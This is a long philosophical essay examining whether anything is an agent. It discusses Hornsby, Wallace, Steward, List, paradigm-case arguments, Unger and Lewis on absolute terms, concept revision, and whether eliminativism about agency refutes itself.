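In *Agency and Actions* (2004), Hornsby rejects premise 2. Suppose someone lets the telephone ring because she does not want to be disturbed. She does this intentionally, but there is no bodily movement for her desire to cause. Hornsby also thinks it is a mistake to start with a series of events and then look for an agent among them. She argues in *Agency and Alienation* (2004) that an action is someone's doing something, so anyone who has identified an action has normally identified an agent too.

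Hornsby illustrates the mistake with a passage from David Hume, who traced the causes of movement back through the muscles and nerves to what he called "animal spirits". He concluded that people have the power to move only these spirits, not their limbs. But people can obviously move their limbs. Hornsby does not conclude that agents are additional causes that start the process. A driver who slams on the brakes causes the car to stop, but she does not cause her own braking.

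Nagel also believed in agents. He treated action as a basic category that cannot be reduced to physical events or to other mental ones. He and Hornsby therefore reverse the argument, reasoning that because there are agents, an action cannot consist only of such events. To conclude instead that there are no agents, an eliminativist has to be more confident in a theory of what actions consist of than in the fact that people do things.

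Reductionists can accept premise 2 and reject premise 3. Wallace does this by distinguishing fundamental things from derivative ones, which exist because of something more basic. A ballet, for example, exists because of how its dancers move, so it is not separate from them, though it is not identical to them either. Wallace thinks that mental events and their effects similarly make up a person's agency, and that having agency makes the person an agent. On this view, the agent makes things happen through the mental events without being identical to them or an addition to them, a possibility the dilemma leaves out.

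Wallace thinks that other reductionists have not explained how there can be agents. Many of them translate statements about agents into statements about mental states that stand in for the agent. But a translation works in both directions, so it leaves open whether the mental states explain how there can be agents or replace them. Wallace's explanation goes in one direction, from the mental events to the agent.

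It also suggests what goes wrong in some defective actions. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have to check that the gas is off. The compulsion draws on something he cares about, his family's safety, but he will check no matter what else he thinks or wants. Wallace says that he is not a "well constituted agent" with respect to checking, because the rest of his mind cannot affect whether he checks. He may still have some control over how he checks, such as by taking care not to drop a hot pan on the cat.

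Wallace describes his account as a sketch, and some philosophers will find it mysterious that two things can be neither identical nor distinct. But there is a simpler reason to doubt premise 3. A storm consists only of moving air and water, yet it blows down trees. Critics can reply that storms cause things without acting, so the example does not show how a collection of events could amount to someone's doing something. Reductionists then need to explain which events amount to an action, and they face the problem of Davidson's climber, whose intention makes him lose his grip by unnerving him. Steward says that every attempt to explain what it is for mental states to cause a movement "in the right way" has been circular or open to counterexamples. This is a serious problem for the standard theory, but there may still be actions even if that theory fails.

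### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the complete facts about any one time, together with the laws of nature, entail everything that happens afterwards. Some philosophers think that it would rule out free will. Steward thinks it would rule out agency as well, a view she calls Agency Incompatibilism. Someone who accepts her view and also believes in determinism could argue as follows:

1. An agent must be able, when it acts, either to make a particular movement or not to make it.
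2. If determinism is true, nothing has this ability, because the past and the laws of nature have already settled every movement.
3. Determinism is true.
4. Therefore, nothing is an agent.

Steward accepts premises 1 and 2. She calls the ability in premise 1 a "two-way power", and her case for it rests largely on how people think about agents. Psychologists have found that, from about three months old, infants treat some things they see very differently from others. Steward argues that people regard these things as the sources of their own movements. In everyday thinking, even the best reasons and firmest decisions are never enough to produce an action, because the agent still has to act. That is why people easily understand weakness of will.

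Two-way powers are compatible with instinct. A bored cat may be unable to resist stalking a mouse, but it can still take one route or another, go faster or slower, and stop to look around. Steward requires only that the cat could have avoided the precise movements it makes.

Incompatibilists often argue that determinism would make it unfair to blame people because they could not have done anything else. On that argument, people would still be agents. Steward holds that determinism would rule out moral responsibility because there would be no agents to hold responsible.

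But Steward does not accept premise 3, and physicists have not established it. When a photon hits a half-silvered mirror, quantum mechanics gives it a 50% chance of passing through. On some interpretations of the theory, hidden facts determine what the photon will do, and on others nothing does. Steward adds that determinism is a claim about all facts, including those about revolutions and stock market crashes. Even if the laws of physics were deterministic, showing that physical facts settle everything else would take a further argument, which she thinks would belong to metaphysics.

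She accepts that physicists might one day prove her wrong. If they did, she would withdraw her claim that agency requires indeterminism rather than conclude that there are no agents. This may seem inconsistent, because if two-way powers are part of the concept of an agent and nothing has them, it seems to follow that nothing is an agent.

However, people often keep a concept after giving up a central belief about the things it applies to. Scientists once thought that atoms were indivisible, and they still believed in atoms after physicists split them. By contrast, when people stopped believing in magical powers, they stopped believing in witches. Two-way powers seem more like indivisibility than magical powers. If determinism were true, a cat that jumps off a wall would still differ in an important way from a cat that falls off it, and people would still need words for the difference.

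Compatibilists reject premise 1, on which the argument mainly depends, so they do not need physicists to settle whether determinism is true. The standard theory allows for actions in a deterministic world, because beliefs and desires can cause movements even if earlier events made those beliefs and desires inevitable. Steward thinks this theory misdescribes the ordinary concept of agency. But even if she is right about what people ordinarily assume, they may be assuming more than agency requires.

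List agrees with Steward that agency requires alternative possibilities, but he thinks such possibilities are compatible with determinism in physics. Suppose a person's brain can be in either of two physical states, *a*<sub>1</sub> or *a*<sub>2</sub>, and that in both she wants chocolate and knows where it is. The laws of physics lead from *a*<sub>1</sub> to her eating the chocolate and from *a*<sub>2</sub> to her leaving it. The same mental state can therefore lead to either outcome, even though each physical state can lead to only one. List concludes that the world could be deterministic at the level of physics and indeterministic at the level of psychology.

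*Compatibilist Libertarianism* objects that determinism in physics would still leave agents without alternatives. In the chocolate example, the woman's brain is in one of the two states, and only one outcome can follow from that state. List replies that whether psychology is deterministic depends only on psychological states, which are just as real as physical ones. His notion of possibility is coherent but weaker than Steward's. A two-way power is supposed to settle a question that is still open, but the physical state of the woman's brain has already settled whether she will eat the chocolate.

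### Ultimate sources

A different demand on agents would be impossible to meet whether or not determinism is true:

1. An agent must be the ultimate source of its own goals.
2. To be the ultimate source of its goals, it must have chosen them on the basis of earlier goals that it also chose, and so on without end.
3. No finite being can make an endless series of choices.
4. Therefore, no finite being is an agent.

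Indeterminism does not help, because if someone gets a goal by chance, they have not chosen it either.

The argument resembles one that Galen Strawson makes about moral responsibility. Steward quotes his view that people are "truly self-determined" only if they have somehow determined how they are. She also quotes Robert Kane, who defines free will as the power to be the ultimate creator of one's own purposes. But these are conditions on moral responsibility and free will. To conclude that there are no agents, one must apply them to everything that acts, as premise 1 does, and it is hard to find a reason to do so. A dog chasing a ball is acting, for example, even though it never chose to like chasing balls.

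Many philosophers do not think free will requires ultimate origination. Strawson's essay *Luck Swallows Everything* describes compatibilists who think people can be free even if their genes, upbringing and chance encounters entirely determined their characters. On this view, dogs are free agents too.

Steward also rejects premise 1, although she is not a compatibilist about agency. She thinks animals are the sources of their movements because nothing earlier makes those movements inevitable, and that they don't also need to be the sources of their purposes. She says everyone's values come from somewhere, and an account of moral responsibility that required otherwise would demand the impossible. She is undecided about whether moral responsibility requires more than agency does in this respect, but leans towards the compatibilists.

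One could weaken premise 1 to say that an agent must be the source of some of its goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil similarly require that agents be able to develop new goals. But their capuchin monkeys meet this requirement, and so do people who take up the cello because they already love music. The weaker premise is more plausible, but it no longer leads to the conclusion that there are no agents.

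### Can explanations do without agents?

So far, the replies have been defensive. List also has a positive argument that agents are real:

1. The best explanations of human behaviour describe people as agents who choose between options and control what they do. This description is indispensable to those explanations and compatible with the rest of science.
2. If a description is indispensable to the best explanations of something and compatible with the rest of science, it is reasonable, at least provisionally, to believe that what it describes is real.
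3. Therefore, it is reasonable, at least provisionally, to believe that agency is real.

To support premise 1, List imagines asking one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and, the next day, another to take him to King's Cross. Both times he arrives where he wanted to go. A physical description of the two journeys would involve very different and extremely complicated events in brains and cars, and it would be hard to see what the journeys had in common. It is much easier to say that each driver understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there.

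List thinks scientists already follow the rule in premise 2. Physicists, for example, believe in fields because they need them to explain what they observe. It would be absurd to deny that unemployment exists because it doesn't appear in quantum mechanics, and List thinks people make the same mistake when they reject agency because they can't find it among particles or neurons. The argument also covers some animals, since List thinks that beliefs, desires and intentions are indispensable for explaining what "higher" animals do, according to a review of his 2019 book *Why Free Will Is Real* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The argument offers less support for the agency of bacteria, since biologists may be able to explain how they swim without mentioning goals.

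The argument is also stronger for agency than for free will. List discusses an objection from Rosen, who asks whether the human sciences need people to have real alternatives or only to believe that they have them. List replies that decision theorists distinguish the options available to someone from the ones she considers, so they cannot mean only imagined options. But even if Rosen is right, scientists still have to describe people as having beliefs and goals. One could therefore accept the argument for agency while remaining sceptical about free will.

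Eliminativists answer that a description can be useful without being true. Sailors can navigate by treating the stars as fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth, although there is no such sphere. Demons may once have been part of the best available explanation of certain behaviour, though they do not exist either. List can accept the demon example, because he says only that belief in agency is reasonable for now. He would give up his conclusion if scientists found better explanations that did not mention agents.

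The requirement that agency be compatible with the rest of science is a more serious limitation. An eliminative materialist thinks that neuroscience conflicts with the existence of beliefs, and someone who accepts Steward's view and determinism thinks that physics conflicts with two-way powers. List cannot use his argument to refute them, because its first premise assumes that they are wrong. He has to answer them separately, as he tries to do by distinguishing between levels.

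But the example of the sailors also creates a difficulty for eliminativists. The imaginary sphere works because the stars are so far away that their positions relative to one another hardly seem to change, and the Earth's rotation makes them appear to turn together. An eliminativist needs a similar explanation of why treating taxi drivers as agents works so well. The obvious explanation is that something in the driver registers where the passenger wants to go, something else makes her want to take him there, and the two together lead her to drive to the right station. On a functional account of belief and desire, this explains how she is an agent.

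## If nothing is an agent, is the concept of agency idle?

Suppose that one of the arguments that nothing is an agent succeeds. People may then seem to have no reason to keep the concept, because it would not help them tell one thing from another:

1. A concept is useful only if it sorts things into those it applies to and those it doesn't.
2. If nothing is an agent, the concept of an agent puts everything in the same group.
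3. Therefore, if nothing is an agent, the concept is idle.

An eliminativist who already believes that nothing is an agent will infer that people should drop the concept, while someone who finds the concept obviously useful will infer that agents exist and the eliminativist's standard is too strict. For example, if an agent must have chosen all its own goals, then neither dogs nor stones are agents, and the word doesn't help anyone predict how differently they behave.

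Both inferences depend on premise 1. Philosophers argued about similar principles in the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in debates about other concepts.

### Words that work in pairs

In 1942 the American philosopher Norman Malcolm pointed out that many words work in pairs, such as "vague" and "clear". He thought that each word gets its meaning from the contrast with the other. If philosophers persuaded everyone that all words are vague, people would stop calling any word clear, and calling a word vague would no longer be informative. But some words would still be easier to apply than others, so people would need a new pair of words for the old distinction.

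The distinction between acting and merely having things happen to one seems useful even if nothing is an agent. If everyone agreed that nobody ever acts, they would still want to distinguish someone who jumps into a river from someone who falls in.

Grant (1956), in *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments*, objects that philosophers who make such sweeping claims are usually drawing an analogy rather than proposing a change in language. The analogy may be good even if the change in language would be pointless. His main example is Descartes's worry that we may always be dreaming. If all experience were dreaming, "dreaming" would seem to contrast with nothing. Grant thinks the real question is whether there is another kind of consciousness that stands to waking life as waking life stands to dreams. That question makes sense even if no one has had such an experience. An eliminativist could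 similarly say that jumping into a river is more like falling in than people suppose, and less like real action would be if there were any.

Grant also points out that if all words were vague, "vague" would still have a contrast elsewhere, since some outlines are vague and others are clear. This point helps local eliminativists more than global ones. Someone who says that no plant is an agent can explain what plants lack by pointing to dogs, while someone who says that nothing is an agent has to rely on a definition or an imagined case.

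Some words seem to apply only if there are real examples of their opposites. *Excluded-Opposite Arguments* (1981) discusses Gilbert Ryle's argument that coins could not all be counterfeit, because a counterfeit requires genuine coins. Even this argument shows only that genuine coins must have existed at some time, since someone could have melted them all down. Falling is also unlike counterfeiting, because a leaf can fall even if nothing has ever jumped.

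Ernest Gellner, a critic of Malcolm's kind of philosophy, thought the demand for contrast undermined itself. If every word needs a contrast, then so does "contrast", so there must be some language that works without contrast. Ludwig V, a contributor to an online philosophy forum, replies that one can always make a contrast by adding "not". But if that is enough, the demand is easy to meet, because "agent" and "not an agent" differ in meaning even if nothing is an agent.

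### Paradigm cases

The paradigm-case argument is a more direct way to show that a standard is too strict. The philosopher Susan Stebbing gave a well-known example in 1937. The physicist Arthur Eddington had written that stepping on a plank is "like stepping on a swarm of flies", because matter is mostly empty space, and that the plank has no solidity. Stebbing did not doubt the physics, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Susan Stebbing*, she replied that "solid" just means having properties such as those of a plank, so it is nonsense to say that a plank is not solid.

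In *The nature of the physical world*, Eddington explained that by calling a table "substantial" he meant that it consists of "substance", not merely that it stays up when he leans on it. If nothing consists of substance in this demanding sense, then planks, water and air all fail his standard equally, and it does not help explain why people can stand on planks but not on water or air.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* sets out a version in two steps, which Antony Flew used to defend free will. The same steps can defend agency:

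1. People sometimes walk to the kitchen because they want tea.
2. Walking to the kitchen because one wants tea is a paradigm case of acting, the kind of example people use to explain what acting is.
3. Therefore, people sometimes act.

An eliminative materialist will reject premise 1 because it mentions wanting. Other eliminativists can accept it if "walk" means only that people's legs move in a certain way, so for them the argument depends on premise 2.

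Flew at first thought that the meaning of "free will" guaranteed that there were examples of it. Watkins replied in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument* (1957) that by this reasoning there must also be miracles, since "miracle" has a meaning too. He also gave the example of spies, who try not to look like spies. People understand the word "spy", but it is conceivable that every convicted spy was innocent and that there has never been one. Flew later avoided this objection by adding a separate premise that the examples are real.

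Gellner and John Passmore raised a different problem, which is that people can explain a word with real examples while making false assumptions about them. In a superstitious society, parents might teach children the word "miracle" by describing how the chief suddenly recovered from an illness. The recovery really happened, but the parents assume a spirit caused it, and if they are wrong, it was not a miracle. Passmore thought that people similarly assume nothing causes a bridegroom's choice when they say he is marrying of his own free will.

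The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that critics like Passmore need evidence that ordinary speakers assume this. People say that a man who marries for love does so freely and that a man who marries at gunpoint does not. But fear explains the second man's "I do" much as love explains the first man's, so people don't seem to be distinguishing uncaused choices from caused ones. Steward's claim that people think of agents as having two-way powers raises the same question. The evidence about infants does not show that they think of an agent's movements as unsettled until the agent acts.

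Watkins also objected that if "solid" means "like a desk", then "desks are solid" is a tautology, and "you cannot rebut anyone with a tautology"; if desks are only plausible examples of solid things, they could turn out not to be solid.

Malcolm distinguishes factual mistakes from linguistic ones. Suppose two people see an animal clearly and agree about all its features, but one calls it a fox and the other a wolf. Their disagreement is about words, and they can settle it by finding out what other people call such animals. If an eliminativist agrees with everyone else about what happens when someone goes to make tea, but refuses to call it acting, a reminder of how people use the word is a good reply. But if the eliminativist thinks other people have a false belief about what happens, such as that the person's brain had not already settled what they would do, then the disagreement is about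 the facts, and the paradigm-case argument cannot resolve it.

### Empty concepts with uses

Premise 1 of the idle-concept argument is false in any case, because some concepts are useful even though they apply to nothing.

A perpetual motion machine would run forever without a source of energy. No such machine exists, but the concept lets engineers reject a class of designs without building them. In 1586 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin used the impossibility of perpetual motion to work out how weights balance on slopes. He imagined a loop of equal, evenly spaced balls draped over a triangular block with one slope twice as long as the other. Four balls lie on the long slope, two lie on the short one, and the rest hang underneath.

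If the loop began to slide, each ball would soon take the next one's place. The arrangement would then be the same as before, so the loop would keep sliding forever. Since that is impossible, the loop must stay still. The balls underneath hang symmetrically and pull equally on both sides, so removing them changes nothing. The four balls on the long slope must therefore balance the two on the short one.

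Stevin's argument also ignores friction. No real slope is frictionless, but physicists use the idea to explain how things slide down real ones. An object on a slope at angle *θ* accelerates at

*g*(sin *θ* − *μ* cos *θ*),

where *g* is 9.8 m/s² and *μ* measures the friction. On a 30° slope, this gives 2.4 m/s² if *μ* is 0.3 and 4.6 m/s² if *μ* is 0.03. Without friction it would be 4.9 m/s². The ideal case separates the effect of gravity from the effect of friction, and the smoother a real slope is, the closer it comes to the ideal.

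Watkins mentions the word "vacuum", which his dictionary defined as space empty of matter. Perhaps no region of space is completely empty, but engineers still compare vacuums by how little gas they contain. Normal air pressure is about 100,000 pascals, whereas the pressure in an ultra-high vacuum is less than a millionth of a pascal.

A concept that applies to nothing need not be idle. Even if nothing is an agent, it doesn't follow that the concept of an agent is idle without a further premise, such as that the concept's only use is to apply to things. Someone arguing that it is idle would have to show that nobody needs it to say what is impossible, or to explain or compare cases that come close to agency. Whether the concept is idle may also depend on the purpose it is used for. The concept of a witch doesn't help a farmer find out why his cow died, but historians need it to explain why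 his ancestors accused their neighbours.

### "Agent" as an absolute term

The philosopher Peter Unger's work on words like "flat", which he calls "absolute terms", suggests how an empty concept of agency could still be useful for comparisons. According to *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger's "A Defense of Skepticism"* (Hauptli, 2013), Unger defines an absolute term by denying a relative one. For example, a surface is flat if it is "not at all bumpy". Surfaces can be more or less bumpy, but strictly speaking a surface with any bumps is not flat.

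Unger concluded that hardly anything is flat. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, describes the argument. Someone says that the pavement is flat, and Unger gets them to agree that their desk is flatter. But it sounds inconsistent to call one thing flatter than another that is flat, so they have to admit that the pavement is not flat. Unger can then find something flatter than the desk, and so on. Even if he is right, builders still need to know whether one floor is flatter than another, and they can compare the floors by how close each comes to having no bumps.

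"Agent" could work the same way. Suppose that an agent must have complete control over what it does. Nobody meets this standard, because nobody controls every slight movement of their hands. But a concert pianist comes closer to it than a beginner, and a dog that can break off a chase comes closer than a moth that keeps flying into a lamp. If having more agency means being closer to complete control, one could then say that the dog has more agency than the moth even though nothing is an agent. Dung's account rules this out because it gives all non-agents the same score of zero.

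This combination of eliminativism and degrees works only if some things can come closer than others to meeting the standard for agency. If agency requires beliefs and no brain state quite fits the ordinary idea of a belief, some states may still fit it better than others. The rats in the outcome devaluation experiments, for example, would come closer to having beliefs than a bacterium does.

Two-way powers are different because, if determinism rules them out, nothing comes closer to having them than anything else. A cat, for example, would lack them as completely as a stone does.

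The same is true if an agent must be the ultimate source of its goals, which would take an endless series of choices. Someone who chose her career because of values she had chosen earlier has made more of the required choices than someone who drifted into his. But both would still have infinitely many left. One could rank people by how many they have made, but the ranking would not show who is closer to finishing.

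### Lewis on shifting standards

Lewis agrees with Unger that it is inconsistent to call one thing flatter than another that is flat, but he does not conclude that pavements are not flat. He thinks the standards for applying a word can change during a conversation. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for many purposes, but not for a map-maker. If someone says Italy is boot-shaped and nobody objects, the standards are low, and it is also fine to call France hexagonal. If someone points out how Italy differs from a boot, the standards rise.

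When Unger says that the desk is flatter than the pavement, he raises the standards for flatness. Bumps on the pavement that were too small to matter before now count, so it is no longer true enough that the pavement is flat. But the person who called it flat under the old standards was not wrong. Lewis compares the two claims to "It is morning" said in the morning and "It is afternoon" said in the afternoon, which do not contradict each other.

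Complete control over one's movements may be a raised standard of this kind. If a woman says at dinner that her brother passed the salt, and he passed it in the ordinary way, she is right. A guest who replies that nobody controls exactly how their fingers move may have introduced a standard on which nobody does anything, but that does not make her mistaken. Lewis noticed that standards are easier to raise than to lower, though he didn't know why. This may make it seem that the guest has discovered something about her brother, when the guest has only changed the standard.

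Unger later doubted that there was a right answer about how such words work. In *Philosophical Relativity* (1984), he argued that no fact determines whether "the field is flat" is true by everyday standards, as Lewis thinks, or false but close enough to the truth to be useful.

Lewis's reply also does not help with every concept. A pavement can be flat by everyday standards, but there are no everyday standards by which someone with Tourette's syndrome is possessed by a demon. If "agent" always implies a two-way power, and nothing has one, then nothing is an agent even by less precise standards. Someone who wants to keep the concept must then deny that the word always implies this, or change what it means.

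### Discarding and revising concepts

When people discover that they were badly mistaken about something, they sometimes conclude that it does not exist and sometimes that it exists but is different from what they thought. In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. But metals become heavier when they burn, which Antoine Lavoisier explained as the metals combining with oxygen from the air, and chemists stopped believing in phlogiston. They continued to believe in atoms after learning that atoms have parts, even though the word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable".

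One difference between atoms and phlogiston is that atoms, though they turned out to be divisible, could still explain most of what chemists had used them to explain. Chemists had introduced atoms partly to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions, and that explanation still works because atoms do not split in chemical reactions. Phlogiston was supposed to explain burning by leaving the burning material, but nothing that leaves the material plays that role.

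Eddington defended a similar revision for furniture. *The Philosopher Versus the Physicist* describes a talk he gave in Cambridge in 1938 in reply to Stebbing, who had said that physicists are not concerned with chairs. Eddington answered that scientific books call the thing they describe a chair, so there was no reason to change usage. He also pointed out that London's transport authority had consulted physicists about its bus seats, and a member of the audience asked whether it had installed chairs or "structures of chairs".

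One test for whether to revise or discard the concept of agency is whether something else could still explain most of what agency was meant to explain. By this test, people should revise the concept if nothing has two-way powers (powers to either do something or refrain from doing it), because something in a cat would still explain why it jumps. The case for discarding the concept would be stronger if brains contained nothing like beliefs or goals.

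Stephen Stich once argued that there are no beliefs, but he later doubted that philosophers have a reliable way to decide such questions. He distinguished the claim that a mature science of the mind will not mention beliefs from the stronger claim that there are none. Eliminativists often infer the stronger claim from the weaker one, concluding that a concept is empty because science has no use for it. The idle-concept argument runs in the opposite direction, inferring that a concept has no use because it is empty.

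Stich realised that the inference also needs a theory of reference, which explains what words refer to. On a descriptive theory, "belief" refers to whatever fits most of what people say about beliefs. If enough of what they say is false, the word refers to nothing. On a causal theory, a word refers to whatever people were in contact with when they introduced it, even if they described it badly. "Agent" would then probably refer to people and animals. But a very loose causal theory would also make "witch" refer to the women accused of witchcraft, which would imply that there were witches. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich explained why he no longer accepted his own argument for eliminativism, which had relied on claims about reference.

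According to Caruso (2015), in *Free Will Eliminativism*, Shaun Nichols holds that even serious errors in the ordinary notion of free will would not settle whether free will exists. Nichols thinks the term is ambiguous because people use different conventions for what it refers to, so "there is no free will" can be true on a strict convention and "there is free will" true on a more generous one. Caruso replies that eliminativism is still the better choice. *Why we should(n't) be discretionists about free will* questions whether Nichols can consistently hold that both sides speak truly and that this removes their apparent disagreement.

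If Nichols's view also holds for agency, people who agree on all the facts about brains and behaviour can disagree only about which convention to use. They might then choose a convention by asking what each would help people do. If people need a word for the difference between jumping and falling, that would be a reason to keep "agent".

### Does revision change the subject?

Manuel Vargas thinks that philosophers should sometimes describe how people think about a concept and then recommend something different. *The Revisionist's Guide to Responsibility* (2005) defends a moderate version of this approach for moral responsibility. In *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency*, Vargas proposes that a revised concept should be scientifically plausible and should justify a sizable part of people's existing practices, attitudes and beliefs.

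Critics object that revising the concept of agency may only change the subject. If agents must have two-way powers, then someone who drops this requirement and concludes that there are agents has not answered the eliminativist. Similarly, redefining a witch as someone whose neighbours accuse her of magic would not answer a person who denies that there are witches in the original sense.

Vargas thinks revisionists need not worry about this. He requires a revised concept to support existing practices, which suggests a way to tell good revisions from bad ones. People who used the old concept of "witch" cared who was a witch because they thought witches harmed others by magic. The new definition picks out many of the same women, but it gives nobody a reason to fear or punish them.

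A concept of agency without two-way powers would be more useful. People would still have good reason to expect a dog to change course when they try to avoid it, to ask a friend why she left early, and to teach a child to tie her shoes. They might have less reason to think anyone deserves blame. If so, the revision would change the subject for a philosopher who cares mainly about blame, but not for most people in most situations.

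Someone who concludes that nothing is an agent still has to work out which of people's ordinary beliefs about agents were false and which were true of something. Once they have done that, they have most of what they need for a revised concept, whether or not they call it "agency". Hilary Putnam had a similar complaint about general arguments that meanings don't exist, which he said do nothing to explain what is wrong with the ordinary concept of meaning.

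### If everything is an agent

The argument that agency is an idle concept if nothing is an agent also applies if agency is just the power to make things happen, because then almost everything is an agent. A contributor to *The contrast theory of meaning*, an online discussion of Gellner, covers both cases by saying that a meaningful word should pick out a "non-empty proper subset" of the things under discussion, which means at least one of them but not all.

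This requirement is too strong for the same reason as before. Isaac Newton's conclusion that every object with mass attracts every other was informative because people had long believed that the heavens and the Earth followed different laws. It would have been less interesting if it had applied to fewer things. A concept that applies to everything can also support comparisons. Every object has a temperature, for example, but people can still sort objects by how hot they are.

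Everything could have at least a little agency without this being a serious problem, as long as the differences in amount were the ones people care about. Defining agency as making things happen does not meet this condition. A boulder that rolls down a hill and blocks a road makes much more happen than a cat that jumps onto a wall, so the boulder would be more of an agent than the cat.

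## Can anyone coherently give up the concept of agency?

An eliminativist who concludes that nothing is an agent might decide to give up the concept. But deciding seems to require an agent, so her plan may seem to defeat itself. Whether it does depends on what she gives up. She might stop believing that agents exist, stop using "agent" and similar words, or stop mentioning agents when she explains events. She might also try to give up the standpoint from which people consider their options and decide what to do.

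A person can give up the belief that something exists without giving up the word for it, as atheists do with "God". A person can also make decisions, such as what to have for lunch, without ever having heard the word "agent".

### Asserting that there are no agents

Philosophers have long accused eliminative materialists, who deny that there are beliefs and desires, of refuting themselves. In *Saving Belief*, Lynne Rudder Baker (1987) argued that such views threaten "cognitive suicide". If nobody believes anything, nobody believes eliminative materialism or has good reason to accept it. It also becomes hard to say how an assertion differs from a meaningless noise, or a lie from an honest mistake.

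The objection is easy to adapt to agency:

1. Anyone who asserts that there are no agents performs an action.
2. Anything that performs an action is an agent.
3. Therefore, if anyone asserts that there are no agents, there is at least one agent.

This does not show that a world without agents is impossible. "Nobody is speaking" is false whenever someone says it aloud, but it is true of an empty room. Similarly, Earth had no agents before life began, although nobody was there to say so. The argument would still refute an eliminativist who is speaking now, so she has to reject one of its premises.

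The original objection to eliminative materialism was that a statement is only a string of marks or noises unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate, so the theory would be meaningless if it were true. Churchland replied at the end of his 1981 paper that this objection assumes a theory of meaning that already includes beliefs. If that theory conflicts with eliminative materialism, the theory of meaning may be the one to reject.

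He illustrated the mistake with a parody that he credited to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought that living things differ from dead ones by containing a substance called vital spirit. One of them could have argued that anyone who denies vital spirit refutes himself, because if he is right, he has no vital spirit, so he must be dead and his words mean nothing. But being alive never depended on vital spirit. Likewise, people may be able to assert things without having whatever the eliminativist says nobody has.

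In 1990 Michael Devitt made a related criticism of transcendental arguments, which try to show that something must exist because people could not think or speak without it. He objected that these arguments attribute to eliminativists the notions they want to replace. An eliminativist may have to use the word "assert" until she has a better one, but she does not have to accept her opponents' account of asserting.

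Slagle (2020), in *Yes, Eliminative Materialism Is Self‐Defeating*, still defends the objection, on the grounds that nobody can argue for eliminativism or even contemplate it without using the categories it rejects. The parody also has a weakness, because biologists can now explain life without vital spirit, while eliminativists have no comparable account of assertion. But the seventeenth-century critic of vital spirit had no good account of life either, and he was right. The lack of an account of assertion is a reason to doubt eliminativism, but it does not show that eliminativism contradicts itself.

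The charge of self-refutation therefore fails as a proof, because it relies on an account of assertion that the eliminativist disputes. How much trouble it causes her depends on what she denies. If she denies only that anyone has two-way powers, she can say that her brain registered some evidence and produced a sentence in response, which seems to be enough for an assertion. If she denies that anything in her represents the world or guides what she says, she does not contradict herself, but she gives her listeners no reason to treat her words as evidence about anything.

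### Granny's beer

Lycan calls arguments from cognitive suicide "hopeless" and thinks that eliminativism about beliefs is perfectly coherent. He rejects it for a reason he takes from G. E. Moore. Some idealists had argued that there are no material objects, and Moore pointed out that he would then have no hands. If an argument is valid, nobody can consistently accept its premises and reject its conclusion, but Moore could consistently keep believing that he had hands and reject a premise. He had seen and felt his hands countless times, whereas the idealists' premises were abstract claims about what anything that exists must be like.

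Lycan makes the same comparison for beliefs and desires. He is more certain that Granny wants a beer than he could be of any purely philosophical premise. He thinks every argument for eliminativism needs at least one such premise to get from scientific findings to the conclusion that nobody has ever believed anything.

His method works just as well against the arguments that nothing is an agent. Someone who made tea this morning has better evidence that she made it than she has for the claim that agents must have chosen all their own goals.

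Lycan accepts that common sense has been wrong before, for example about whether the Earth moves, but he points out that observation and scientific theory corrected it, and that philosophical intuition has a much worse record. Ann Wilbur MacKenzie suggested to him that linguists might make the philosophical premise unnecessary by discovering what "believes" implies. In Lycan's deliberately absurd example, they find that it implies having a live turtle in one's brain, so it follows that nobody believes anything. He replies that science probably can't refute an implication that plainly belongs to the word's meaning, and that any implication science could refute won't plainly belong to it.

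Two-way powers fit this pattern. Physicists could in principle show that nobody has them, but it is far from clear that "she made tea" implies that she had such a power.

Lycan allows that science might force people to distinguish an undemanding sense of "believe" from a more demanding one, as it did with "solid". If "act" also has two senses, the tea example proves less, because the woman can be sure that she made the tea in the everyday sense, but not that she met every condition philosophers have placed on agency.

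### Words and explanations

Giving up the word "agent" is easy, since most people rarely use it except for occupations such as estate agent. Verbs like "throw", "promise" and "hide" also imply that someone is doing something, and they are harder to avoid, but trying to avoid them is not incoherent. The eighteenth-century physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg suggested saying "it thinks", as German speakers say "it flashes" when there is lightning. An eliminativist could likewise report a throwing of the ball without mentioning a thrower.

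Replacing the concept of agency might achieve very little. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points out that the concept belongs to a family that includes choice, action and autonomy, so nobody can replace it without replacing the others too. If the new words serve the same purposes as the old ones, the eliminativist has changed only the vocabulary.

People can also leave agents out of their explanations. A geologist acts when she writes a report on a landslide, but the report need not mention any actions. She could be accused of refuting herself only if she claimed to explain everything, including how she came to write the report. Baker argues that concepts such as belief and intention are indispensable when people try to understand the world. If so, an explanation of science would have to mention beliefs and intentions.

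Churchland imagined how neuroscientists might do without such concepts. In their theory, the state of a brain at any time is a set of "solids" in a space with four or five dimensions, and laws describe how the solids move and interact. A sincere utterance is a one-dimensional projection of one of these solids, so, like a shadow, it carries some information about its source but leaves most of it out. The theory would explain learning, mental illness and differences in intelligence.

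This sketch is coherent, though Churchland admitted that it lacked substance. He added that such a theory might have no noticeable effect on everyday life. The same neuroscientists could leave agents out of their theory and still ask who did what in ordinary conversation.

### The standpoint of decision

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that a rational being cannot act except under the idea of freedom. Someone making up her mind has to think of the outcome as depending on her own reasoning, and cannot at the same time think of it as the work of some outside influence. Kant concluded that she really is free from a practical point of view, meaning that every law that would bind a free being also binds her. He did not think this proved her freedom as a matter of theory.

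John Searle gives the example of a determinist in a restaurant who tells the waiter that he will just wait and see what he orders. He is still making a decision, because refusing to choose is itself a choice.

The diner has to treat his order as up to him, but that does not show that it is. Suppose a man spends the evening deciding whether to take the train or the bus the next morning, unaware that a strike has already stopped the trains. He can still deliberate, even though he could not take the train if he chose to. People may need to assume something to make a decision, but the assumption can still be false.

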